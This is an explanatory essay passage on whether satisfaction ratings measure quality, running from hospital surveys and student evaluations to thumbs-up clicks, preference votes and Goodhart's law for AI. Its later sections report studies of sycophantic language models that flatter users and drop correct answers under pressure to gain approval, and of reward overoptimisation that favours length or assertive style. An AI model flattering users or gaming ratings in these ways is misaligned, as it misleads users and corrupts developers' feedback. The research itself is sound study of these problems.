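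Averaging may explain part of the contrast with the 236 older patients. Suppose each rating is the sum of the hospital's quality, which has a standard deviation of 1 across hospitals, and the patient's own mood and temperament, which have a standard deviation of 5. If a hospital's score is the average of n patients' ratings, its correlation with quality is

r = 1/√(1 + 25/n)

r is about 0.20 with one patient and rises to about 0.89 with 100, because the differences between cheerful and gloomy patients largely cancel out. Opinions that are nearly useless individually can therefore be informative when averaged. But averaging can't remove an influence that all of a hospital's patients share, such as unusually charming nurses.

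Like Chang's patients, hospital patients usually can't tell whether their treatment followed guidelines. Their ratings probably correlate with technical performance because staff who answer the call button promptly and explain each drug also tend to give the right drug on time. In HCAHPS data, communication with nurses had the strongest correlation with overall satisfaction. Comfort mattered less, with cleanliness ranked sixth of eight topics and noise at night last.

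Some studies also link higher satisfaction to lower spending and fewer readmissions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports a finding by Tsai and colleagues that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid $2,698 less on average for major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. The difference came mainly from lower spending on care after discharge and fewer readmissions. Fenton and colleagues found the opposite pattern for spending. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites work by Boulding and colleagues linking satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning to a lower risk of readmission within 30 days.

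Patients' satisfaction ratings may sometimes reflect the outcome of their treatment. A literature report from Monash Health (2023) includes a study in which surgical patients were less likely to be satisfied if they had complications or returned to hospital within 30 days. Patients can answer the HCAHPS survey up to 42 days after discharge, so some reply after a complication has appeared. Their ratings then carry information about the result, but they don't show that patients could have recognised good surgery before they knew the result.

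Defenders of patient surveys argue that the hospital studies' results are more trustworthy than Fenton and colleagues' mortality findings because hospital patients are describing one recent stay. Fenton's respondents had to sum up a year of care from every doctor they had seen, and four of their five questions were about how doctors communicated. The defenders also object that Fenton and colleagues adjusted for risk using self-reported health, whereas the hospital studies used clinical data.

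Systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question according to fixed rules, have had mixed results. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle et al., 2013) summarised 55 studies and found consistent positive associations between patients' experience, safety and clinical effectiveness. Some of the health outcomes were patients' own ratings of their health, so a patient's general outlook could have influenced both those ratings and their reports of their care.

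Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reached a similarly favourable conclusion about clinical outcomes, hospital safety and adherence to recommended care. Ron Hays, who co-wrote that review, also worked on the study of 236 older patients, so the two findings don't come from rival groups of researchers.

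King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) revisited the question of safety in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* and were less confident. Of the 30 studies they included, seven found consistent positive associations, six found none and 17 had mixed results. Seven of the mixed studies leaned towards a positive association, five leaned towards none, and in the other five the result depended on the analysis. No study found that worse experiences went with better safety.

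King and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Many studies gave little information about who had declined to answer. Twelve also compared patients' experience with opinions, usually from staff, about the hospital's safety culture. Those opinions are a useful check, because nurses can see errors that patients miss, but they are not measured outcomes. All six studies that found no link measured experience by overall satisfaction, but five of the seven consistently positive studies also used only that measure. These results therefore give little reason to think that more specific questions would work better.

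### Student evaluations and later courses

Patients choose their doctors and differ in how ill they are, which complicates studies of them. The US Air Force Academy avoids much of this problem by randomly assigning students to the teachers of compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the academy's records on 10,534 students to compare evaluations of calculus professors with what their students achieved.

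All sections of the calculus course had the same syllabus and exams. The professors marked the exams together, with one marking the first question for every student and another the second, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only their own class's grades. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whatever their main subject, so discouraged students couldn't hide the effects of poor calculus teaching by dropping the subject.

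Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on students' scores in calculus itself and in later courses that required calculus. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised students' scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. In the calculus course, that was about 0.6% of the total marks, so the effect on any one student was small.

Students gave better evaluations to professors whose classes did well in calculus, with a rank correlation (which compares the order of two lists) of 0.36. But professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did worse in later courses, with a rank correlation of -0.31. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in evaluations and seventh for results in calculus. Even when students rated how much they had learned, higher scores went with worse later results.

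Carrell and West could only speculate about the reason. Less experienced professors may have kept closely to the exam material, while more experienced ones taught a broader understanding that helped students later. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder afterwards. If that were the main cause, good later results would partly reflect the students' reaction to bad teaching.

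The evidence that students penalise lasting learning is also weaker than the rank correlations suggest. Carrell and West reported results for six evaluation questions, and three of the negative associations with later results were significant only at the 10% level. Their 2008 working paper, which covered more subjects, described evaluations more mildly as "poor predictors" of later achievement. It is safer to conclude that evaluations failed to identify the professors whose teaching lasted than that they reliably favoured the worst ones.

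*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar result at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students performed better in later courses, the study's measure of effectiveness, tended to receive lower evaluations. In a 2011 working paper, Braga and colleagues put the average difference between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43% of a standard deviation. This figure compares the two extremes, so it is not directly comparable with the Air Force Academy's figure for a one-standard-deviation improvement.

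Braga and colleagues explain the result by assuming that students rate how much they have benefited from or enjoyed a course so far. A demanding teacher could then get lower ratings for the extra work before students had benefited from it. Braga and colleagues support this assumption with their finding that evaluations changed with the weather. The weather is a clear confounder because it can't change what a teacher has already taught.

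### When learning feels like failure

Students can misjudge their learning even without a long delay. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to lectures or to active instruction, in which students spend much of the class working on problems. The lecturers were experienced and highly rated. The content and handouts were identical for both groups, and the instructor didn't try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

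Students in the active classes scored higher on tests but felt that they had learned less. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Did I actually learn something* summarises the researchers' explanation that active learning takes more mental effort, which students may interpret as a sign that they are learning badly. A smooth lecture is easy to follow and creates an illusion of learning. ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* adds that beginners in a subject are poor judges of their own progress.

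Other classroom studies partly agree. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of surveyed students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The students reported only their perceptions, so the survey alone can't show which classes learned more. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two versions of a statistics workshop. Students in the active version had greater knowledge and confidence, but they did not give better evaluations or report higher satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

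*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found the opposite in a trial with medical students, who felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures and enjoyed them more. Students therefore don't always take the effort of active learning as a sign that they are learning less. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had degrees and a year of medical school behind them, may have been better at judging their own learning. They also mention the difference in subject matter, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

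### Online stars and laboratory tests

Products might seem easier to judge, because buyers take them home and use them. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. They covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, chosen so that buyers would largely agree on what makes a product better.

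The two sets of scores barely agreed. A product with a higher user rating had only a 57% chance of performing better than one with a lower rating, compared with the 50% expected at random (CU Boulder, 2016).

Laboratory scores are an indirect measure of how good a product is to own, and a tester may miss a fault that appears after two years. De Langhe and colleagues also looked at the prices of used products, reasoning that reliable products keep more of their value. User ratings didn't predict those prices either. Factors such as fashion and brand reputation also affect resale prices, but those prices don't depend on Consumer Reports' choice of tests. This makes it harder to attribute the disagreement between user ratings and laboratory scores to the tests.

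Many of the averages came from too few ratings to be informative. As with hospital scores, more ratings would reduce the noise from individual buyers but wouldn't remove the influence of price. More expensive products got higher ratings. An early version of *Navigating by the Stars* reports that consumers believed ratings reflected value for money, meaning quality minus price. If that were so, a high price should have lowered a product's rating.

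Buyers also lack the comparison that a tester makes. Someone may be delighted with their blender because they have never used a better one. A parent can judge whether a car seat is easy to fit, but will probably never find out how well it protects their child in a crash.

Defenders of user ratings argue that they help people choose products they will enjoy. This is reasonable for headphones, where comfort matters and a laboratory may measure it badly. De Langhe and colleagues tested whether stars indicate technical performance, which is what many shoppers take them to mean. Their results don't show whether stars predict enjoyment.

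### How far observation explains the results

Much of this evidence fits the idea that ratings follow results people can observe. Surgical patients know when they have had a complication, and those who have had one are less satisfied. Students at the Air Force Academy gave higher ratings to professors who helped them with the current course, but couldn't yet know how they would do in the next one. The older patients were unlikely to notice when a doctor left out a recommended test.

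Direct experience isn't always enough for an accurate rating, however. The physics students took part in the lesson and still drew the wrong conclusion from it, because they could feel the effort but not the learning it produced. To rate accurately, people also need to know what their experience is evidence of. Similarly, people can use a product every day without knowing how it compares with its rivals.

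Hospitals are an exception because their satisfaction scores correlate with technical performance that patients mostly can't see. Training staff only in how they talk to patients could weaken that correlation. The existing research provides little evidence of how often this happens, because none of the 30 studies that King and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial. The studies compared hospitals and patients as they were, so they can't show whether a hospital that tries to raise its satisfaction scores also becomes safer.

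## Which objections apply to thumbs-up clicks and preference votes

Service researchers were objecting to questionnaires in which a customer rates one firm. A thumbs-up button is like a questionnaire of this kind with only one question. But in a preference vote, one person compares two answers to the same prompt, so some of the things that distort a customer's score affect both answers equally.

### A rating written as a sum

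A simple equation helps to keep the objections apart. Suppose that a person's rating of a response is

R = V + S + A - E + N

V is visible quality, the part of the response's quality that the person can detect. S is the appeal of the response's style, including length, layout and tone. A is the extra approval the response earns by agreeing with the user. E is what the user expected, and N is noise, such as mood, haste and misclicks. The developer learns something about R only if the person chooses to rate.

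The response's actual quality is Q = V + U, where V is the part the user can see and U is the part the user can't. An error that the user misses makes U negative. U doesn't affect the rating, however large it is.

The factors that affect a rating don't simply add up, because one can change another. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertively worded output. Confident wording can therefore raise a rating both because people like it and because they overlook more mistakes.

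### Why expectations cancel in a preference vote

When one person compares answers 1 and 2, the vote depends on the difference between their ratings:

R1 - R2 = (V1 - V2) + (S1 - S2) + (A1 - A2) + (N1 - N2)

Subtracting one rating from the other cancels E, because the person had the same expectation for both answers. The same happens when one traveller uses SERVQUAL to compare two hotels of the same type. Someone who expects an 8 and gets answers worth 7 and 5 may give both a thumbs-down, while someone who expects a 4 may give the same two answers a thumbs-up. But both people would vote for the answer worth 7.

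British exam boards have compared their grading standards by having judges decide which of two exam scripts is better. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, Bramley (2007) shows algebraically why a judge's severity doesn't affect the result. The judge's impression of each script depends on the script's quality, the judge's severity and random error. Severity affects both impressions equally, so it cancels out when the judge compares the scripts, and a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree on which is better.

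*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models with preference votes, proves that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the votes the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, even if that amount differs from prompt to prompt. The votes therefore contain no information about the amount. If a model's answers to medical questions all became equally worse, votes between pairs of its answers would not reveal the decline.

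A single score still depends on what the rater expected and how severely they rate. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) is about the problem that people use numerical scales differently and nobody knows exactly how. Scores can also depend on the type of user. In the *GAUGE* simulations, anxious AI-simulated customers had the same rate of task success as sceptical ones, but the satisfaction scores that an AI model assigned to the two groups' conversations differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

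A score on a 100-point scale can record finer distinctions than a comparison, which records only which item won. However, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that individual scores were often noisier than comparisons.

Whether a user's expectations of the two answers cancel out depends on how developers set up the vote. If users see the models' names, they may expect more from a famous model than from an unknown one. Arena avoids this by hiding the names until after the vote. Even then, an impressive first answer could raise the standard a user applies to the second.

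Personal standards also affect votes again when voters have more than two choices. To choose "both bad", a voter has to decide what counts as good enough. Users reject both answers more readily on some prompts than on others, so Fradkin and colleagues let the appeal of this option vary with the prompt. Ties raise a similar problem, because people differ in how close two answers must be before they call them equal. The exam boards' studies allowed no ties, and in some, undecided judges were told to toss a coin.

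Thumbs ratings depend partly on what users expect, so advertising that raises expectations could lower the share of thumbs-up. An A/B test reduces this problem because random assignment gives the two groups similar expectations on average, at least at the start. Comparing this year's thumbs with last year's does not, since users may have become used to better answers.

An experimenter could test the argument by telling some users that a model is excellent and others that it is mediocre, then showing everyone the same answers. If the theory is right, the users who expect less should give more thumbs-up, but votes between two anonymous answers should barely differ between the groups. A large difference in the votes would be evidence against the cancellation argument. If neither the thumbs-up nor the votes differed, expectations would matter little for AI ratings of any kind.

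### Style, agreement and unseen errors do not cancel

Style affects a preference vote whenever the two answers differ in style, and seeing them side by side could increase that effect. Bramley describes a contrast effect in which a tall person looks taller next to a short one. Similarly, a long, neatly formatted answer might look more thorough next to a brief one. If so, votes would be better than thumbs-up clicks at removing the effect of expectations but worse at removing the effect of style.

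Researchers can test the effect of style by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) did this with school exam scripts. For the tests of neatness and spelling, volunteers copied each script twice, once faithfully and once with a single kind of improvement. The same person wrote both copies, so the judges could not be reacting to differences between two people's handwriting.

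That paper also describes an earlier experiment by Bramley in which judges tended to rank scripts with blank answers below scripts with wrong ones. The difference was worth about two marks but was not statistically significant. If AI users judge the same way, they will tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know".

If the style objection holds for length or formatting, a longer or better formatted version of the same content will win more than half the votes. But a win wouldn't prove that the voters were mistaken, because good formatting can make an answer better. To test whether votes measure accuracy, researchers need to see whether people choose the more attractive answer even when it is less accurate.

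Agreement works in much the same way, except that its effect depends on whether the rater has a stake in the answer. If the objection is right, an answer that flatters the user should get higher ratings from the person who wrote the prompt than from a paid annotator. Similar ratings from both groups would be evidence against this explanation, as would users giving lower ratings to answers that endorse their mistakes.

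As with hospital scores, averaging many ratings cancels out tastes that differ between users, such as a liking for emoji, but not tastes that most users share. A model can therefore still raise its average rating by agreeing with each user, even when users hold opposite opinions. A model that always defended one political position would annoy users who disagreed, but one that adapted its position to each user could please them all.

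No kind of rating reflects errors that the user doesn't notice. If answer 1 has a hidden error and answer 2 doesn't, the difference in quality includes U1 - U2, but the vote does not. Seeing two answers can help a little. If they give different dates for the same event, the user learns that at least one is wrong. The user may then check the date or simply trust the answer that sounds more certain.

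If this objection is right, ratings should track accuracy well when users can check the answer, for instance by running code, and badly when they can't. Experts' ratings should also track accuracy better than beginners' ratings. The objection would be much weaker if beginners reliably preferred the more accurate answer on questions they couldn't check. That could happen if careful answers also tended to be clear and well organised, much as hospitals with better technical care tend to have more satisfied patients.

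### Who rates, and what the noise contains

Self-selection affects thumbs data more than preference votes. The share of thumbs-up depends on who chooses to click, as in a satisfaction survey. On Arena, a visitor who prefers answer 1 has no obvious reason to be more eager to vote than one who prefers answer 2, because both answers are anonymous and every voter sees the models' names afterwards. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to favour either answer directly, although it probably gives extra weight to visitors with strong preferences.

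Self-selection remains a risk, however. Fradkin and colleagues note that users may be more likely to vote when a response suits their tastes, so the researchers have to assume that voters' tastes are similar whichever models and responses appear. Developers can avoid most of the problem by paying annotators to judge every pair they receive. In thumbs data, they could measure self-selection by asking a random sample of users for a rating and persuading nearly all of them to answer. If the sample ranked the models in the same order as the users who volunteered ratings, self-selection would matter little for choosing between models, even if the volunteers' overall share of thumbs-up was unrepresentative.

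The noise term may also include more than random mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording and order of the options bring to mind. For example, an annotator rating a routine greeting may have no preference.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random answers would largely average out, so these changes suggest that the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Judging harm is harder than choosing between a good answer and a bad one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings plausibly reflect stable preferences when the difference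 in quality is clear.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a rating measures the right thing. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. Preference votes don't remove this difference. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) states that individual judges' biases cancel only if the judges perceive differences in quality using shared criteria. In that study, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. Those judges knew the subject and had guidance on what to value, whereas chatbot users could produce an equally reliable ranking because they all liked long answers.

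### A worked example with near-equal responses

How much these objections matter depends on how much the responses differ in quality. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that

rating = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × style

where quality and style are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The rating then also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its correlation with quality is 0.80. Most developers would be happy with such a measure.

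Now suppose that the responses come from several strong models, so that quality varies only a quarter as much while style varies as before. The formula hasn't changed, and users care about quality as much as they did. But the correlation falls to

0.8 × 0.25 / √(0.8² × 0.25² + 0.6²) = 0.2 / 0.63 ≈ 0.32

The ratings now mostly reflect style, because style is the main way in which the responses still differ.

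A developer might next generate 16 responses and keep the one with the highest rating. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for dividing such a gain between two independent, normally distributed parts of a score, in which each part's share is proportional to its variance. Quality accounts for 64% of the gain in rating when it varies widely, but only 10% among the near-equal responses.

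| | Quality varies widely | Near-equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of rating with quality | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Rise in quality from keeping the top-rated of 16 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Rise in style from keeping the top-rated of 16 | 1.06 | 1.68 |
| Rise in quality if the developer could select on quality itself | 1.77 | 0.44 |

Selecting on ratings still improves quality in both cases, but among the near-equal responses the developer gets an answer that is much more stylish and only slightly better. More raters wouldn't help, because the example contains no noise and assumes everyone likes the same style.

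*GAUGE* found a similar loss of precision when an AI judge, not a person, ranked customer-service agents. The judge ranked the less successful agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs whose verified success rates were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose rates were close. Any imperfect measure, not just ratings, does worse on close pairs. This matters because a developer choosing between two release candidates is often comparing models of nearly equal quality.

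### Goodhart's law

Selecting the top-rated response turns the rating from a measure into a target. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

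In the worked example with widely varying quality, the correlation between rating and quality is 0.80 across all responses but only about 0.48 within the top-rated tenth. Some responses in that tenth are rated highly because they are good and others because they are stylish, and it is hard to tell which from the rating alone.

People disagree about whether this counts as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, include it as the "regressional" type and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that a measure that was always imperfect hasn't become worse. The objection has some merit here, because an extra point of rating predicts 0.8 points of extra quality among both top-rated and average responses. The correlation is lower among the top-rated ones only because their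 ratings are so similar. A developer's main mistake would be to expect quality to rise as much as the rating did.

The other mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe can do more damage. In the extremal type, selection pushes responses outside the range where the measure worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In the causal type, two things are correlated but one doesn't cause the other. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. The adversarial type involves someone with different aims, such as a company that tunes its model to win votes on another organisation's leaderboard.

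El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome of selecting by a measure also depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an independent discrepancy. If both are normally distributed, as in the worked example, the correlation between measure and goal among top-scoring items shrinks towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation can become negative, and further selection does harm. This could happen with AI ratings if a few responses won enormous approval through flattery, since the highest ratings would then go mostly to flattering responses. For discrepancies of this kind, they suggest that even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe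 for selecting less than about the top 14% of items.

If only the regressional type of Goodhart's law applies, quality should keep rising as developers train and select harder on ratings, though by less than the ratings imply. If quality fell while ratings kept rising, that would be evidence of one of the more harmful mechanisms. If verified quality rose as much as expected from the ratings, even under strong selection among near-equal responses, Goodhart's law would be a poor guide to AI ratings.

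## Experiments that change the tone or agreeableness of AI responses

Researchers have tested whether confidence or agreement raises ratings by having language models write the same answer in different ways. It is hard to change only one trait this way, because a model told to sound confident may also make more claims, and one told to agree may also sound warmer. Differences in ratings could therefore be partly due to these other changes.

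### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began by examining which faults lower a rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by people and four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked the texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the user's request lowered it much less.

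Crowdworkers may not care much about factual errors, or they may not notice them. A second experiment, with 1,500 texts, suggests that they often don't notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers again marked the errors. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. These figures leave out texts in which the model refused to answer:

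| Instruction to the model | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found that the assertive texts were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain an error. Crowdworkers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive texts as the researchers did, even though their instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The assertive wording seems to have led them to miss errors they could have detected.

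The researchers' own figures are rough. The sample covered five sets of instructions, with about 60 texts for each if they divided it evenly, and they acknowledge that their judgments weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap of 22 percentage points for assertive texts is too large to be sampling error. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about readers is less likely to be out of date.

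More assertive texts also tended to get higher ratings. A third group of crowdworkers scored how assertive each text was, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness makes a text seem better or whether good texts seem more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions gives some evidence that assertiveness makes a text seem better, because the cautious texts received the lowest ratings and the assertive ones were rated slightly higher than those written without an instruction.

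However, some of the cautious texts deserved their low ratings. The researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin. In the cautious version of its answer, the model said it knew little about the subject, described ordinary gin instead and recommended a recipe website. Someone who wanted a recipe would reasonably prefer a confident answer that contained one.

The way researchers ask for a rating can also change how well it reflects errors. Crowdworkers who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. Users who click a thumbs-up button aren't prompted to check for errors first.

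### Agreement in personal disputes

Advice about a quarrel is harder to check than a date or a recipe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rate such advice higher when it takes their side. *Science* later published a longer version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

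In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose four posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive answer or a version that the model had rewritten to agree with the forum. Each verdict came in both a neutral tone and the tone of a close friend.

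Participants rated the supportive answers about 9% higher in quality. The friendly style made no significant difference to the quality rating, so the higher ratings seem to be due to agreement alone. This evidence is unusually clear because most experiments on sycophancy change tone and agreement together. However, it covers only one aspect of style, and length or layout could still affect ratings.

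In another experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to either approve or disapprove of the participant's behaviour. Participants again rated the approving version about 9% higher. They also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

The two experiments produced the same percentage. If people reward agreement because their pride is at stake, the effect might be larger when the conflict is their own, but the experiments aren't a fair test of this because participants in the first were asked to put themselves in the author's place.

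The supportive answers also made participants judge themselves to be more in the right, by about 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They made participants less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 10% respectively. When Cheng and colleagues analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

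For the imagined disputes, it is reasonable to call the supportive answer worse, at least by the forum's standards. But nobody established who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved well, and they would have been right to rate unfair criticism low. The 9% difference is therefore between approval and condemnation. The researchers didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

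In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an AI that affirmed their views or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Participants rated the agreeable AI 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their worth and strengths. They also felt more certain about what to do next after talking to it. But they rated the two AIs about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (a difference of 0.07, not statistically significant).

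These participants could therefore distinguish feeling supported from being informed when the questionnaire asked about each, whereas a single thumbs-up would have combined the two. However, the two versions may have differed in tone as well as agreeableness. Both had the same instructions on tone, but the researchers used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral answers, which could have made them colder.

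### An accurate assistant that people liked less

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, to remain respectful, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A "soft-sycophantic" version was told to be supportive but could still raise concerns gently. A "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy.

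The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to one of these versions and had them discuss three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the unmodified model. Participants also trusted the objective version less than the unmodified one (3.73 against 4.26) and found it less respectful than any other version.

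The objective version did much better in a separate test of accuracy under pressure. Each version answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed around common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. At the end, the objective version was correct 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on general knowledge questions without pressure, so the objective version did better because it gave in less, not because it knew more.

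The experiment shows that an instruction that makes a model more reliable can also make it less popular. A developer who chose between the objective version and the unmodified model on satisfaction alone would have picked the unmodified model, which abandoned correct answers more easily. As Naveed and Fain point out, the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The people who rated the models never saw the test of whether models abandon correct answers, and the proposals these people discussed have no agreed right answer.

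Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they didn't separate agreement from tone. The objective version lost more points for respect than for satisfaction, which could mean that it sounded brusque despite its instructions, or that people hear disagreement itself as disrespect. The difference matters because a developer can teach a model to disagree more politely, but that won't help much if users want to be told they are right. The experiment on imagined disputes supports the second explanation, since a friendlier style didn't raise ratings there, but a friendly style isn't the same as tactful disagreement.

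In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They asked one of the four versions for feedback at least twice and then revised their drafts. An AI grader that didn't know which version each person had used scored the emails from 0 to 5. The emails improved by an average of 0.24 to 0.34 points, depending on the version, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions.

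People who used the objective version added more words to their emails, about 15 on average compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but the grader didn't find their final drafts better. This weakens the case that approval is misleading. If the objective version's franker feedback had produced much better emails, users' lower satisfaction ratings for it would look like a serious mistake. However, the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The satisfaction ratings also came from the policy discussions, so they don't show how users felt about blunt comments on their own writing.

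### Whether people want still more agreement

The hard-sycophantic version was no more popular than the unmodified model, which had the highest average satisfaction of the four versions. With about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference. The unmodified model was already agreeable. On three sets of questions in which the user states a view, it sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, whereas an impartial model would do so about half the time.

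A much larger experiment also found no preference for extra sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more sycophantic version. The share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning was 62% in the ordinary version and 77% in the more sycophantic one.

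People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. The same people rated both versions, so the result doesn't depend on one group rating more harshly than another.

The researchers could detect these tiny differences only because they had ratings of about 10,000 conversations. With 400 ratings, the standard error of the difference in usefulness would be roughly 0.09, which is larger than the difference. The experiment is stronger evidence that people don't want more sycophancy than that they notice it and give lower ratings because of it.

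It also provides some evidence that ratings partly reflect quality. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Participants didn't know which version they had, but they rated the more informative one slightly higher. They also rated conversations with GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than conversations with the older GPT-4o. Extra sycophancy changed ratings by less than that, whether it raised or lowered them.

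The ordinary chatbot didn't push people further towards their initial leaning, even though it gave them more arguments for it than against it. People who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they ended up about as far apart as they would have without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialist researchers, and 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive the two sides apart.

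Conlon and Schwardmann fairly object that the experiments on personal disputes compare a sycophantic AI with one that opposes the user, so they can't show whether sycophantic advice is worse than none. But few of the thirty decisions in their own study threaten anyone's self-image. People may lose much more pride when they learn that they treated a friend badly than when they learn that they miscalculated a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity.

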